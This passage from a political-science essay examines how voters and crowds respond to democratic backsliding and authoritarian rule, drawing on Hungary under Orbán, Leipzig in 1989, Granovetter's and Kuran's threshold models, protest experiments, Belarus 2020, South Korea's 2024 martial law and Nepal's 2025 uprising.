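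The political scientist Larry Bartels gave a less hopeful explanation in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He found that many Republicans were prepared to accept antidemocratic measures, and he attributed this more to ethnic antagonism than to support for Donald Trump. Reassuring people that Democrats respect election rules might do little if their main fear is losing power to other ethnic groups.

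Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an experiment by Erik Nisbet and Chloe Mortenson, Americans' financial interests often outweighed their commitment to democratic norms. The results suggest that campaigners who appeal to abstract ideals will persuade few voters unless they also address economic concerns.

These explanations are compatible, but they require different responses. Accurate information about the other party can help voters who fear it will cheat first, while voters who would knowingly give up a free press for lower taxes need a candidate who offers both.

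### Evidence of stronger resistance

Other surveys give a more favorable picture of the public. Drawing on interviews with more than 45,000 Americans, Derek Holliday and colleagues found in *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (2024) that overwhelming majorities in both parties opposed violations of democratic norms. Almost nobody supported partisan violence. Opinion stayed stable during the 2022 election campaign, and people whose representatives denied the result of the 2020 election were no more antidemocratic than others. Holliday and colleagues conclude that the danger comes mainly from politicians who act against their own voters' views.

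This is consistent with Graham and Svolik's findings, since their respondents also disapproved of violations in general. A person can sincerely oppose closing polling stations and still vote for a candidate who wants to close them. But if most people already disapprove of a violation, the public could respond more quickly, because opponents don't have to change people's values, only make it easier to act on them.

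Attitudes can also improve. Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short interventions in a single experiment on about 32,000 Americans. Many made people feel warmer toward the other party, but far fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices. The interventions that were most effective at reducing this support corrected false beliefs about the other side or showed what happens when a democracy collapses. These results support Braley's explanation and suggest that campaigns to make partisans like each other may leave their tolerance of violations largely unchanged.

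Experiments with invented candidates probably overstate how much voters punish violations, because respondents see the violation stated as fact, whereas a real politician denies it and friendly media defend it. But a survey gives people no time to hear criticism from friends, newspapers or rivals in the party, so it may miss resistance that builds slowly.

Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall found that Republicans who denied the 2020 election result did roughly two to three points worse in statewide races in 2022 than other Republicans. This is close to the realistic estimate in Graham and Svolik's experiment and to the loss in Montana, though other weaknesses in these candidates may have contributed to the gap.

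Vote choice may also be too crude a measure, since people disgusted with their own party rarely find the other one attractive. In three newer experiments, 8,800 Americans were told about ballot fraud, misinformation or gerrymandering by their own party. Few said they would vote for the opposition, but participants felt less attached to their party, and blatant violations even made some feel warmer toward its rivals. Similarly, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the number of Republicans who displayed their party identity on Twitter fell and stayed lower. People who no longer feel close to their party may eventually leave it, especially if an acceptable alternative appears.

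### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Hungary shows how long voters can take to stop an aspiring autocrat. In a Yale press release, *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Svolik named it among the younger democracies where voters had failed to do so. Viktor Orbán had been prime minister since 2010, when his party, Fidesz, and its ally won two thirds of the seats in parliament. They could then change the constitution without other parties' votes, and within two years they had adopted a new one and rewritten the election law.

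Parliament passed these laws in public, so there was almost no concealment delay. Tens of thousands of people protested in Budapest in January 2012, the day after the new constitution took effect, but Orbán won three more elections.

| Election | Winner | Share of party-list vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 67% |
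| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 71% |

Tolerant voters were only part of the reason Fidesz stayed in power. In 2014 and 2018 most voters chose other parties, but they split their votes among several, and the election rules gave Fidesz two thirds of the seats.

The final stage went much faster. On 2 February 2024 Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man involved in a child abuse case. She resigned eight days later. Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider whose former wife had countersigned the pardon as justice minister, broke with the government and drew tens of thousands to a rally in March. His Tisza party won almost 30 percent in the European election that June. On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in the national parliament, and Orbán conceded the same night. Turnout was a record 79 percent.

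| Measured from | Time until Orbán's defeat |
|---|---|
| The election of April 2010 | 16 years |
| The protest of January 2012 | 14 years 3 months |
| The pardon scandal of February 2024 | 2 years 2 months |

Most of Orbán's measures were already well known when he won in 2022, so concern for democracy can't explain why the change came in 2026. The economy had worsened in between, with annual inflation passing 25 percent in early 2023 and weak growth afterwards. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review by the pro-democracy network D-Hub, describes how Magyar's campaign stayed focused on bread-and-butter issues. He visited more than 700 towns and villages, and over 2,500 local groups turned national enthusiasm into votes. Orbán's AI-generated propaganda failed to persuade voters.

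But economic and democratic complaints were hard to separate. Magyar accused the government of using patriotic language to hide the transfer of public wealth to well-connected people, an objection to both the cost and the abuse of power. The European Union had also withheld billions of euros from Hungary over rule-of-law violations, so even a voter who cared only about money had a reason to want independent courts. The pardon was more a moral scandal than an attack on democratic rules, and its effect resembles Graham and Svolik's finding that voters punish personal misconduct more severely than undemocratic positions.

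Magyar also made it easier for Fidesz voters to defect. He was a conservative who shared some of Orbán's positions on migration and Ukraine, so the distance between their platforms, which matters in the model, was small. Voters on the left had to compromise more on policy to support him. Most opposition parties withdrew to avoid splitting the vote, among them the Socialists, who called the electoral system "legalised cheating", and no left-wing party won a seat. Even against a conservative rival, Fidesz and its ally kept 39 percent of the party-list vote. One election can't prove the model right, but this one fits its prediction that undemocratic leaders are most vulnerable to a rival with similar policies.

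Orbán's defeat only began the correction. His appointees still held many offices, and Bluewin's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) explains that the Constitutional Court could have blocked the new government's reforms if Tisza had won less than two thirds of the seats. The electoral system that had protected Fidesz for years now helped its opponents undo its changes. With only a narrow majority, Tisza might have had to leave much of Orbán's system in place. An elected leader who used AI to weaken checks more quickly might leave voters even less to recover.

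On election night Magyar called on the president, the heads of judicial bodies and the chief prosecutor to resign, and said the new government would remove the judicial officials and the prosecutor if they refused, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Tisza Party Secures Two-Thirds Majority, Fidesz–KDNP to Continue in Opposition* (2026). Within a hundred days, Tisza was reshaping the presidency, the courts and the media, and D-Hub was asking how much leeway defenders of democracy should give the party. The far-right leader László Toroczkai predicted that Tisza would abuse its majority. The government has promised to draft a new constitution and then hold a referendum on it, and expects the drafting alone to take 12 to 18 months.

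## Leipzig 1989 and sudden uprisings

Hungarians could remove Orbán at an election, but people in the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state in the east of Germany, had no free elections and could lose their jobs or their liberty for protesting. About 500,000 people had joined a revolt there in June 1953, which Soviet tanks helped to crush. Lohmann (1997) points out in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. In the autumn of 1989, a weekly march in Leipzig grew from a few thousand people to more than 300,000 in six weeks. The Berlin Wall opened three days after the largest march.

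People in Leipzig had long known that the state restricted their freedom. The concealment and recognition delays had therefore ended well before the 1989 uprising, and almost all of the wait for it was mobilization delay.

### The Monday demonstrations

St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig had held prayers for peace on Mondays since the early 1980s, and small groups of dissidents met around them. On 15 January 1989 about 500 people gathered in the market square to demand freedom of speech and assembly, and the police broke up their march and detained 53 of them, according to a history published by the Bundestag, the German parliament. On 4 September around 1,200 people met at the church with banners calling for "An open country with free people". Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* says agents of the Stasi, the secret police, tore the banners down. The police made many arrests on the next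 two Mondays.

Meanwhile Hungary had opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving for the West. Pollack (2019) argues that television pictures of jubilant refugees left those at home feeling powerless, hopeless and angry.

Most of the crowd estimates below come from bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. Where other sources differ, the table gives a range.

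| Monday | Estimated crowd in Leipzig | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Stasi agents tear down banners |
| 11 September | Unknown | Many arrests |
| 18 September | Hundreds | Many arrests |
| 25 September | 4,000 to 8,000 | First march on the ring road |
| 2 October | Up to 20,000 | Injuries; first chant of "We are the people" |
| 9 October | 50,000 to 70,000 | Security forces do not intervene |
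| 16 October | 120,000 | First reports on East German television |
| 23 October | 250,000 to 300,000 | Protest against the new party leader |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 | Marches in other cities too |

The march of 25 September was partly an accident. Police lines blocked the way from the church to the market, so the crowd moved to a large square, met people waiting in the side streets, and set off along the road that circles the city center. *September 25, 1989*, a page by the Museum in der Runden Ecke, which is in the former Stasi headquarters, says the police were obviously surprised and did not intervene. Pollack adds that the marchers had no visible leader and set off hesitantly after a few people shouted "Let's go".

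A week later the police formed a chain across the ring road to stop a much larger march. On 7 October, the GDR's fortieth anniversary, security forces beat demonstrators in East Berlin. The Chinese army had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square four months earlier. So the people of Leipzig had good reason to expect violence on Monday 9 October. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* records that hospitals cleared whole wards that day, called in staff for the night and prepared extra blood.

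Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting in the city. Six local figures, among them the conductor Kurt Masur and three district secretaries of the ruling party, appealed for calm and dialogue in a message that loudspeakers broadcast across the center. The crowd was far larger than the authorities had prepared for. The acting party chief in Leipzig, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions but got no decision. At about half past six, he and the police commander told their forces to pull back and act only in self-defense. By the time Berlin called back to approve, the march had gone around the ring road.

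Two dissidents filmed the Leipzig demonstration of 9 October 1989 from a church tower. A journalist smuggled the tape to West Berlin, and West German television, which most East Germans could receive, showed it the next evening. Erich Honecker, the head of the ruling party, resigned on 18 October.

The crowd figure that history books give for the decisive night, 70,000, is unreliable. A week later, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported an estimate of 50,000 for that night. In *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹* (2012), the sociologist Opp argues that the 70,000 figure is clearly wrong and became accepted through careless handling of data rather than invention. Any calculation of how fast the crowd grew therefore has a wide margin of error.

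Historians also disagree about who deserves the credit. A 2019 article in the newspaper FAZ credits dissidents who had been organizing for years with carrying the protests from the church into society. But Opp and his colleagues concluded from surveys that opposition groups did little to bring other people onto the streets. Dale, in *East Germany 1989*, accepts their finding, although his impression was that members of the opposition were considerably more likely to attend. Both sides may be right about different weeks. Dissidents bore most of the risk while the crowds numbered in the hundreds, but they could hardly have recruited 300,000 people themselves.

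### A crowd of 100 people

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the best-known explanation of how a few hundred protesters can become a few hundred thousand. It starts from the observation that joining a riot gets safer as the riot grows, because the police can arrest only so many people. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number or share of others who must already be taking part before he or she will join.

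In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the cascade continues until all 100 have joined.

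If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Someone who saw only the results would take the first crowd for radicals and the second for law-abiding citizens watching a lone troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd taking part at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

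r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60 percent have joined, the next count will be everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less. Growth stops when the share protesting, r, equals F(r), the share with thresholds at or below r. For all N people to join, the number with thresholds at or below L must be greater than L at every level L from 0 to N − 1. If this condition fails at any level, the cascade stops before everyone has joined.

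The uniform crowd is artificial, but more natural ones are just as unstable. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how much the thresholds vary, is small, almost nobody riots. As it increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is still 25.

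Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99 percent, and 100 of them gather at random. There is a 37 percent chance that the crowd includes nobody with a threshold of 0, and a 14 percent chance that it includes exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent. So about half of these crowds produce no more than one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly matched the city's mix of thresholds. Police who can identify the few people with the lowest thresholds can stop a protest with few arrests, and AI surveillance could make those people easier to find.

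Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, changed one assumption. Granovetter's people never make mistakes and will wait forever until exactly enough others have joined. In the newer model a person with threshold T (in percent) protests with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where L is the percentage already protesting and a larger m means less randomness. With m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 5 has a 27 percent chance of protesting when nobody else does, and someone with a threshold of 20 has a 2 percent chance. These impulsive acts can carry a cascade across a gap, so a little randomness in individuals made the outcome for the group more predictable. It can even start a protest in a group where nobody has a threshold of zero. But an uprising that needs a lucky start is still hard to date in advance.

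### Hidden opinions

Granovetter took thresholds as given. The economist Timur Kuran asked why a government's opponents can't see how many people share their view. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), published shortly before the events in Leipzig, he argued that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. It goes beyond silence, because people applaud, vote and inform for a government they would reject in a secret ballot.

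In his model each person has a private preference x between 0 (fully for the government) and 1 (fully for the opposition), and must side with one of them in public. S is the share of people he or she expects to support the opposition. The person's satisfaction is

- f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) for supporting the government
- F(S) + N(x) for supporting the opposition

The functions f and F stand for the rewards and punishments for joining each side, which become more favorable as that side grows. N stands for integrity, the comfort of saying what one believes. The model omits the benefit of living under a better government, because one person's declaration has almost no effect on who rules. Kuran thus accepts the free-rider problem that Olson described, and explains protest by what people personally gain or lose from taking a side.

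In the simplest version each function just equals the number in its brackets. A person then joins the opposition when S + x is at least (1 − S) + (1 − x), which works out as

S ≥ 1 − x

Someone with a private preference of 0.8 will openly oppose the government once they expect 20 percent of others to do so. If the government adds a punishment worth 0.2 for opposing it, the required share rises to 30 percent, even though that person's opinion of the government hasn't changed.

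In Granovetter's second crowd, a very small shock may be enough to make everyone join. A person with a private preference of 0.98 has a threshold of 2 percent. If a minor insult raises that preference to 0.99, the threshold falls to 1 percent, the gap in thresholds closes, and all 100 people join. The crowd's average private opinion has moved by one ten-thousandth, a change no poll could detect even if everyone answered honestly.

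Kuran's historical cases included the Russian and Iranian revolutions. Early in 1917 Lenin, then in Switzerland, predicted in a speech that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. Three days before the Romanov dynasty fell, the British ambassador cabled home that "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious". In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive.

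East Germany became a fourth case within months. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that Eastern Europeans had hidden their opinions so well that they misled even themselves about what was possible. He cited a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Wall opened. Asked whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, 5 percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had completely surprised them. People usually exaggerate how much they foresaw, so the true share who expected it may have been even smaller. West Germans were hardly better informed. In a 1989 poll in Scheuch's *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, only 23 percent thought Germany would definitely or probably reunite in the foreseeable future.

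The theory is hard to test. If people hide their private opinions before a revolution, nobody can measure those opinions then, and afterwards supporters of the old government have reasons to claim they always opposed it. Hidden discontent can explain almost any sudden revolution and almost any long calm. Kuran restricted his theory to revolutions that nobody anticipated, and acknowledged that other conflicts develop slowly and openly.

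### What a crowd reveals

Lohmann proposed a different reason for the growth of the crowds. In her earlier study of Leipzig, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), people are unsure how bad the government is, and each knows only part of the answer from personal experience. A demonstration pools some of that knowledge. Residents learn nothing if 5,000 known dissidents march as expected, but if 20,000 people march, the other 15,000 must include some with no history of dissent, and their neighbors may conclude that the government is worse than they thought.

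A crowd's effect therefore depends on how far it exceeds expectations, so a huge demonstration that everyone expected may change little. For the same reason, moderate participants matter more than extremists, who would have marched anyway.

Lohmann also expected protest to decline once it revealed nothing new. The 42 Leipzig marches came in five waves and continued until 1991, and she argues that they slowly died out as they became less informative. In Kuran's model, marching should have become more attractive as it became safer, so the decline seems to support Lohmann's explanation. But people may also have stayed home because they already had what they had marched for.

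The two accounts are compatible, but neither fits 9 October perfectly. That night, people mainly learned that the police would not shoot. That may have been enough to bring out 120,000 people a week later, even if their opinion of the government and their estimate of how many others shared it had not changed.

Lohmann also showed that expectations alone can decide the outcome. In a small model from 1997, a government falls if at least three out of ten people revolt. Its fall is worth 1 to each of them, and each has a private cost of revolting somewhere between 0 and 1. A person revolts if the chance that their participation will be decisive is greater than that cost. The model has three consistent solutions. In the first, nobody revolts and the government survives. In the second, each person revolts with a probability of 3.6 percent, and the government has about a 0.5 percent chance of falling.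 In the third, each person revolts with a probability of 28.2 percent, and the government's chance of falling is about 57 percent. The people, their costs and their grievances are the same in all three, so even a forecaster who knew them perfectly could not tell which solution to expect.

### Three experiments

Most evidence on Leipzig comes from interviews after the event. Opp's team asked 1,300 residents in late 1990 whether they had believed their own participation mattered, and many said yes. Lohmann doubts they would have given the same answer if the revolution had failed. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can change what people believe and then observe what they do.

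The most direct test took place in Hong Kong, where democrats used to march every year on 1 July. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, surveyed 1,234 university students about the 2016 march. A week before it, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed what share of the others did. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students the true figure, 17 percent. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone.

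Good news about turnout discouraged students from marching, the opposite of what Granovetter's and Kuran's assumptions imply. The 873 students who had guessed too low, at about 8 percent on average, raised their expectations when they learned the truth and became less likely to march. The 361 who had guessed too high, at about 36 percent, lowered their expectations and became more likely to march. An ordinary survey would have suggested instead that expecting company encourages people, because about 26 percent of the students with high guesses planned to go, compared with 14 percent of those with low guesses.

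Cantoni and colleagues found suggestive evidence for several explanations. Students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed, so some may have felt less needed. They also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Marching in a small crowd also shows more commitment, which matters to people with very political friends. The outcome was self-reported, although a separate check suggested that students answered sensitive questions honestly.

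The finding may not apply to a night like 9 October. Hong Kong's march was a regular event in a city that still protected the right to assemble, so a student could skip one year and go the next. Cantoni and colleagues think that people are more likely to encourage one another to join a single confrontation that will end with either the dictator's fall or the movement's defeat. That seems reasonable, but nobody has run the experiment under those conditions. Such a comparison is no longer possible in Hong Kong. In 2003 a march of about half a million people made the government withdraw a national security bill, but in March 2024, after the authorities had jailed or driven out much of the opposition, the legislature passed a similar one.

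*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether 500 young married men in Riyadh misjudged what others privately thought. The men met in groups of about 30 from the same area. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true share in their group. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had been told, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives, but the rise in actual employment was too small to rule out chance.

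The experiment supports the first half of Kuran's theory. A whole neighborhood can share an opinion that nearly everyone there thinks is unusual, and learning how many others hold it can change what people do. But the experiment only corrected a mistake about other people's views. It didn't test the fear of punishment, because people didn't risk arrest by using the job-matching service.

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority must be to change a group's convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, pairs of participants saw a photograph of a face and earned money if they typed the same name for it. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. Minorities smaller than 25 percent failed, while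 those that reached about 25 percent won over most of the group. In one case, a single additional person changed the outcome.

The jump looks very similar to the one in Granovetter's model. The 25 percent figure is less useful, since the theory implies that the tipping point changes with conditions such as how long people remember past rounds. The figure also comes from a game in which everyone wants to agree and nobody cares which name they choose. A quarter of East Germans would have been about four million people, many times the largest Leipzig crowd.

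### Belarus, 2020

In Belarus, hidden discontent came into the open, but the government survived. On 9 August 2020, officials announced that Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, had won about 80 percent of the vote. Protests began that night. Police detained nearly 7,000 people within four days and beat many of them in custody, which drew far more people into the streets. On 16 August, perhaps 200,000 people marched in Minsk. The next day, workers at a state factory, whom Lukashenko had counted as supporters, shouted "Leave!" at him.

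If Alexander Lukashenko had stayed in office in Belarus only because people hid their opposition, he should have fallen within weeks. Protesters marched every Sunday into November 2020, but the army and riot police stayed loyal apart from scattered resignations. At the end of August, Vladimir Putin said that Russia had formed a police reserve to send if the situation got out of control. The authorities forced opposition leaders into exile or prison, and had detained more than 30,000 people by the end of the year. Lukashenko claimed another election victory in January 2025.

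Threshold models focus on the number of protesters, but a government can survive very large protests if its soldiers and police keep obeying orders. They have thresholds too, because refusing an order is safer when colleagues also refuse. In Leipzig, commanders had no instructions from Berlin, and the Soviet troops, who had put down the 1953 revolt, stayed in their barracks. In Minsk, officers had clear orders and Russian support. Kuran's model can partly account for this because it gives more weight to a lieutenant in the capital than to a peasant in a remote village. But nobody knows before a crisis how much weight each group has or what it will do.

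The models also hold the distribution of thresholds fixed while the protest grows. Lukashenko's police changed it every week by removing the boldest people and showing everyone else the consequences of joining. A movement that does not win quickly may therefore face worse odds the following month, even if most of the public still supports it.

### Long calm and sudden change

Once large protests begin, the outcome can come quickly. These six cases include two in which the government won.

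| Uprising | From | Until | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917 | First mass protests in Petrograd | The Tsar's abdication | 1 week |
| East Germany, 1953 | First strikes in Berlin | Soviet tanks on the streets | 1 day |
| Iran, 1977–79 | Early demonstrations | The Shah's departure | About 16 months |
| East Germany, 1989 | First march on the Leipzig ring road | The opening of the Wall | 45 days |
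| Czechoslovakia, 1989 | Student march in Prague | The end of the Communist Party's constitutional monopoly | 12 days |
| Belarus, 2020 | Election night | The end of the large Sunday marches | More than 3 months |

The list favors fast, famous events, and Iran shows that a surprising revolution can still take more than a year. But every successful uprising on it followed a period of calm far longer than the uprising itself. East Germany had been quiet for 36 years, about 300 times the interval between the ring road protest and the opening of the Wall. Czechoslovakia may have moved faster because its citizens had just watched their neighbors win. According to The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did*, students in Prague began their revolution little more than a week after the Wall opened.

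A long mobilization delay is therefore little help in predicting how much longer people will wait. East Germans could have stayed quiet for thirty-six years because they were content, or because almost all of them were waiting for somebody else to act first. Outside observers can't tell which, and surveys don't help when a government punishes honest answers. An analyst in 1988 could reasonably have called the GDR fragile, but would have had no grounds for predicting an uprising in 1989 rather than 1999.

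More useful signs appeared only after the marches had started. On 25 September a crowd several times larger than the week before walked past police who did nothing, and on 9 October the security forces withdrew from a confrontation they had prepared for. These signs came 45 and 31 days before the Wall opened.

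## South Korea 2024 and Nepal 2025

South Korea's parliament voted down a declaration of martial law in under three hours, and Nepal's prime minister resigned five days after his government blocked most social media. By comparison, the Berlin Wall opened about six weeks after the first march on Leipzig's ring road. The South Korean and Nepali governments acted openly, so people could respond at once.

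### The night of 3 December 2024

Late on a Tuesday evening, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television, citing a threat from "anti-state forces". Yoon, a conservative, had spent months fighting an opposition majority in the National Assembly that cut his budgets and impeached his officials. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a military or public emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's members ask him to (Reuters, *South Korea's short-lived martial law*). The Assembly has 300 seats, so his opponents needed 151 votes, and they had to get into the chamber before soldiers could stop them.

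The times below come mainly from The Korea Times (2024) and Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. Other timelines differ by a few minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:23 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 10:40 p.m. | The opposition calls an emergency session |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| About 11:05 p.m. | Police at the gates start letting legislators in, then close the gates again half an hour later |
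| 12:24 a.m. | Soldiers smash a window and enter the main building |
| 1:02 a.m. | 190 legislators vote unanimously to end martial law |
| 1:00 to 2:00 a.m. | Soldiers begin to leave |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon says he will accept the vote |
| 4:30 a.m. | The government formally lifts martial law |

Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his drive to the Assembly and asked legislators and the public to join him there, according to Dawn. People went out into the streets on a cold December night. Some helped legislators over the perimeter fence, and others stood in front of military vehicles. Inside, staff piled chairs and desks in the corridors to slow the soldiers.

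### What the crowd, the legislators and the soldiers contributed

In April 2025 the Constitutional Court said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. The court did not say which mattered more, but the sequence of events and later testimony provide some evidence.

Only the legislators could legally end martial law. All 190 present voted to do so, including 18 from Yoon's own party, whose leader had opposed the decree from the start. The motion would still have failed if soldiers had kept 40 of the 190 out of the chamber.

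Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned him at about half past midnight, said the Assembly did not seem to have enough members present yet, and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside. Kwak did not carry out the order. Yoon disputed this account and claimed that he had sent the troops to keep order. The Constitutional Court rejected that claim and found that he had ordered the removal of legislators, according to OPB's *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law* (2025).

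Other officers delayed the operation in ways that automated forces would not have. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the command that defends the capital, testified that he had received a similar order from his superior and had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Another colonel, Kim Moon-sang, withheld permission for the special forces' helicopters to enter Seoul's restricted airspace because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight, which delayed them by about 40 minutes. Otherwise, soldiers might have been inside the building by about 11:45 p.m., when many legislators were still trying to reach it.

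The crowd's contribution is harder to separate from the soldiers', since soldiers are more likely to hesitate if they have to push through unarmed people in front of cameras. Kim's delay came before his colleagues had met any crowd, so the crowd did not cause all of the hesitation. It probably mattered mainly because it helped more legislators get inside and made violence riskier for the troops. It did not keep soldiers out of the building. The vote then gave officers a legal reason to withdraw, and they began withdrawing more than two hours before Yoon gave in.

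### From impeachment to a life sentence

Removing Yoon took much longer than reversing his decree. An impeachment motion failed on 7 December because most of his party's legislators boycotted the vote. A week later, enough of them changed sides for a second motion to pass with 204 votes, four more than it needed. A police official estimated that at least 200,000 people were outside the Assembly that day.

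| Step | Time after the declaration |
|---|---|
| Vote to end martial law | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| Formal lifting | About 6 hours |
| Impeachment and suspension from office | 11 days |
| Removal by the Constitutional Court | 4 months |
| Life sentence for insurrection | 14 and a half months |

The court removed Yoon by 8 votes to 0 on 4 April 2025, The Korea Times (2025) reported, and Lee won the election that followed in June. But the public was less united than the court. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* describes crowds for and against the impeachment occupying Seoul's main roads. Many of Yoon's supporters evidently excused him even after watching soldiers break into parliament.

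On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison. It found that he had used troops and police to try to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a "considerable time", according to Business Standard's *Ex-South Korean President Yoon appeals life sentence for martial law decree*. An appeals court is due to rule on his case on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

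The public did not see the preparations. In a separate case, Yoon is appealing a 30-year sentence on a charge that he ordered drone flights in 2024 to raise tensions with North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the trash-filled balloons sent by the North, according to KIRO 7's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. If the charge is true, concealment did delay public notice of part of the plan, and the public could respond quickly only because the last step, declaring martial law, could not be done in secret.

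### Five days in Nepal

Nepal's government acted just as openly in September 2025, when it ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, that had missed a deadline to register with the authorities.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September | The government orders the ban |
| 5 to 7 September | Young activists prepare a demonstration in Kathmandu for Monday |
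| 8 September | Crowds march on parliament, and security forces kill at least 19 people. The home minister resigns, and the government lifts the ban that night |
| 9 September | Crowds defy a curfew and burn parliament and other government buildings. Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigns, and the army takes over security |
| 12 September | Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, becomes interim prime minister |

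People mobilized four days after the ban, and the government lifted it within hours of the shootings. By then, lifting it could no longer save the government, because the protesters also wanted accountability for 19 deaths, on top of their older complaints. An official inquiry counted 76 dead and 2,522 wounded over the two days, according to Telegraph India's *Nepal panel recommends prosecuting ousted PM Oli for 'negligence'*.

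The older complaints help explain why people moved so fast. Young Nepalis had been angry about unemployment and corruption for years, and many had left to work abroad. In the weeks before the march, posts about "nepo kids" contrasted the luxury holidays and designer clothes of politicians' children with ordinary people's lives. TikTok kept working during the ban because it had registered with the government, so people could keep sharing these posts there. Hami Nepal, an existing youth charity that grew out of relief work after the 2015 earthquake, helped call the demonstration and used the chat service Discord to coordinate it.

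So the four days measure how long people took to turn an existing grievance into a march. They had already recognized corruption as a problem, and the ban gave them a common occasion to protest. The authorities also had some warning. The Hans India's *Nepal's probe panel report detailing Sept firing on Gen Z protestors* says the inquiry found that the army had known the demonstration might escalate dangerously.

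Accounts of the inquiry disagree about who was responsible for the killings. The Hans India says that Oli and his home minister told security agencies to "neutralise" the protests. But *Nepal Report Into Deadly Uprising Recommends Prosecuting Ex-PM*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report published by Deccan Chronicle, quotes the inquiry as saying that an order to shoot was "not established". The AFP version fits better with the inquiry's recommendation to prosecute Oli for negligence in failing to stop hours of gunfire.

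Voters replaced the old parties in March 2026, and Balendra Shah, a rapper turned mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister. Legal accountability has been much slower. The Kathmandu Post's *Panel finds no basis to prosecute security chiefs over September killings* (2026) reported that in July a later committee found no basis for charging senior security officials, because forensic evidence was missing and nobody could identify who fired the fatal shots. A year after the uprising, the newspaper's *Two days of Gen Z uprising, two versions of what happened* (2026) reported that the old parties stressed the arson of 9 September, while the new government stressed the shootings of the day before.

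### Why people moved so quickly

Both governments acted openly, and people could date each act to the hour. Nobody needed an expert to explain what soldiers were doing in South Korea's parliament or why Facebook had stopped loading in Nepal. People also knew where to go, because the officials who could reverse the decisions worked in or near each capital's parliament building.

Through live communication, people learned that others were going too, which makes people more willing to join in a cascade. Yoon's decree put the media under military control, but his government left the internet running, and millions watched the break-in as it happened. Nepal's ban failed to slow the organizers down, partly because some platforms still worked and people could reach the blocked ones through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

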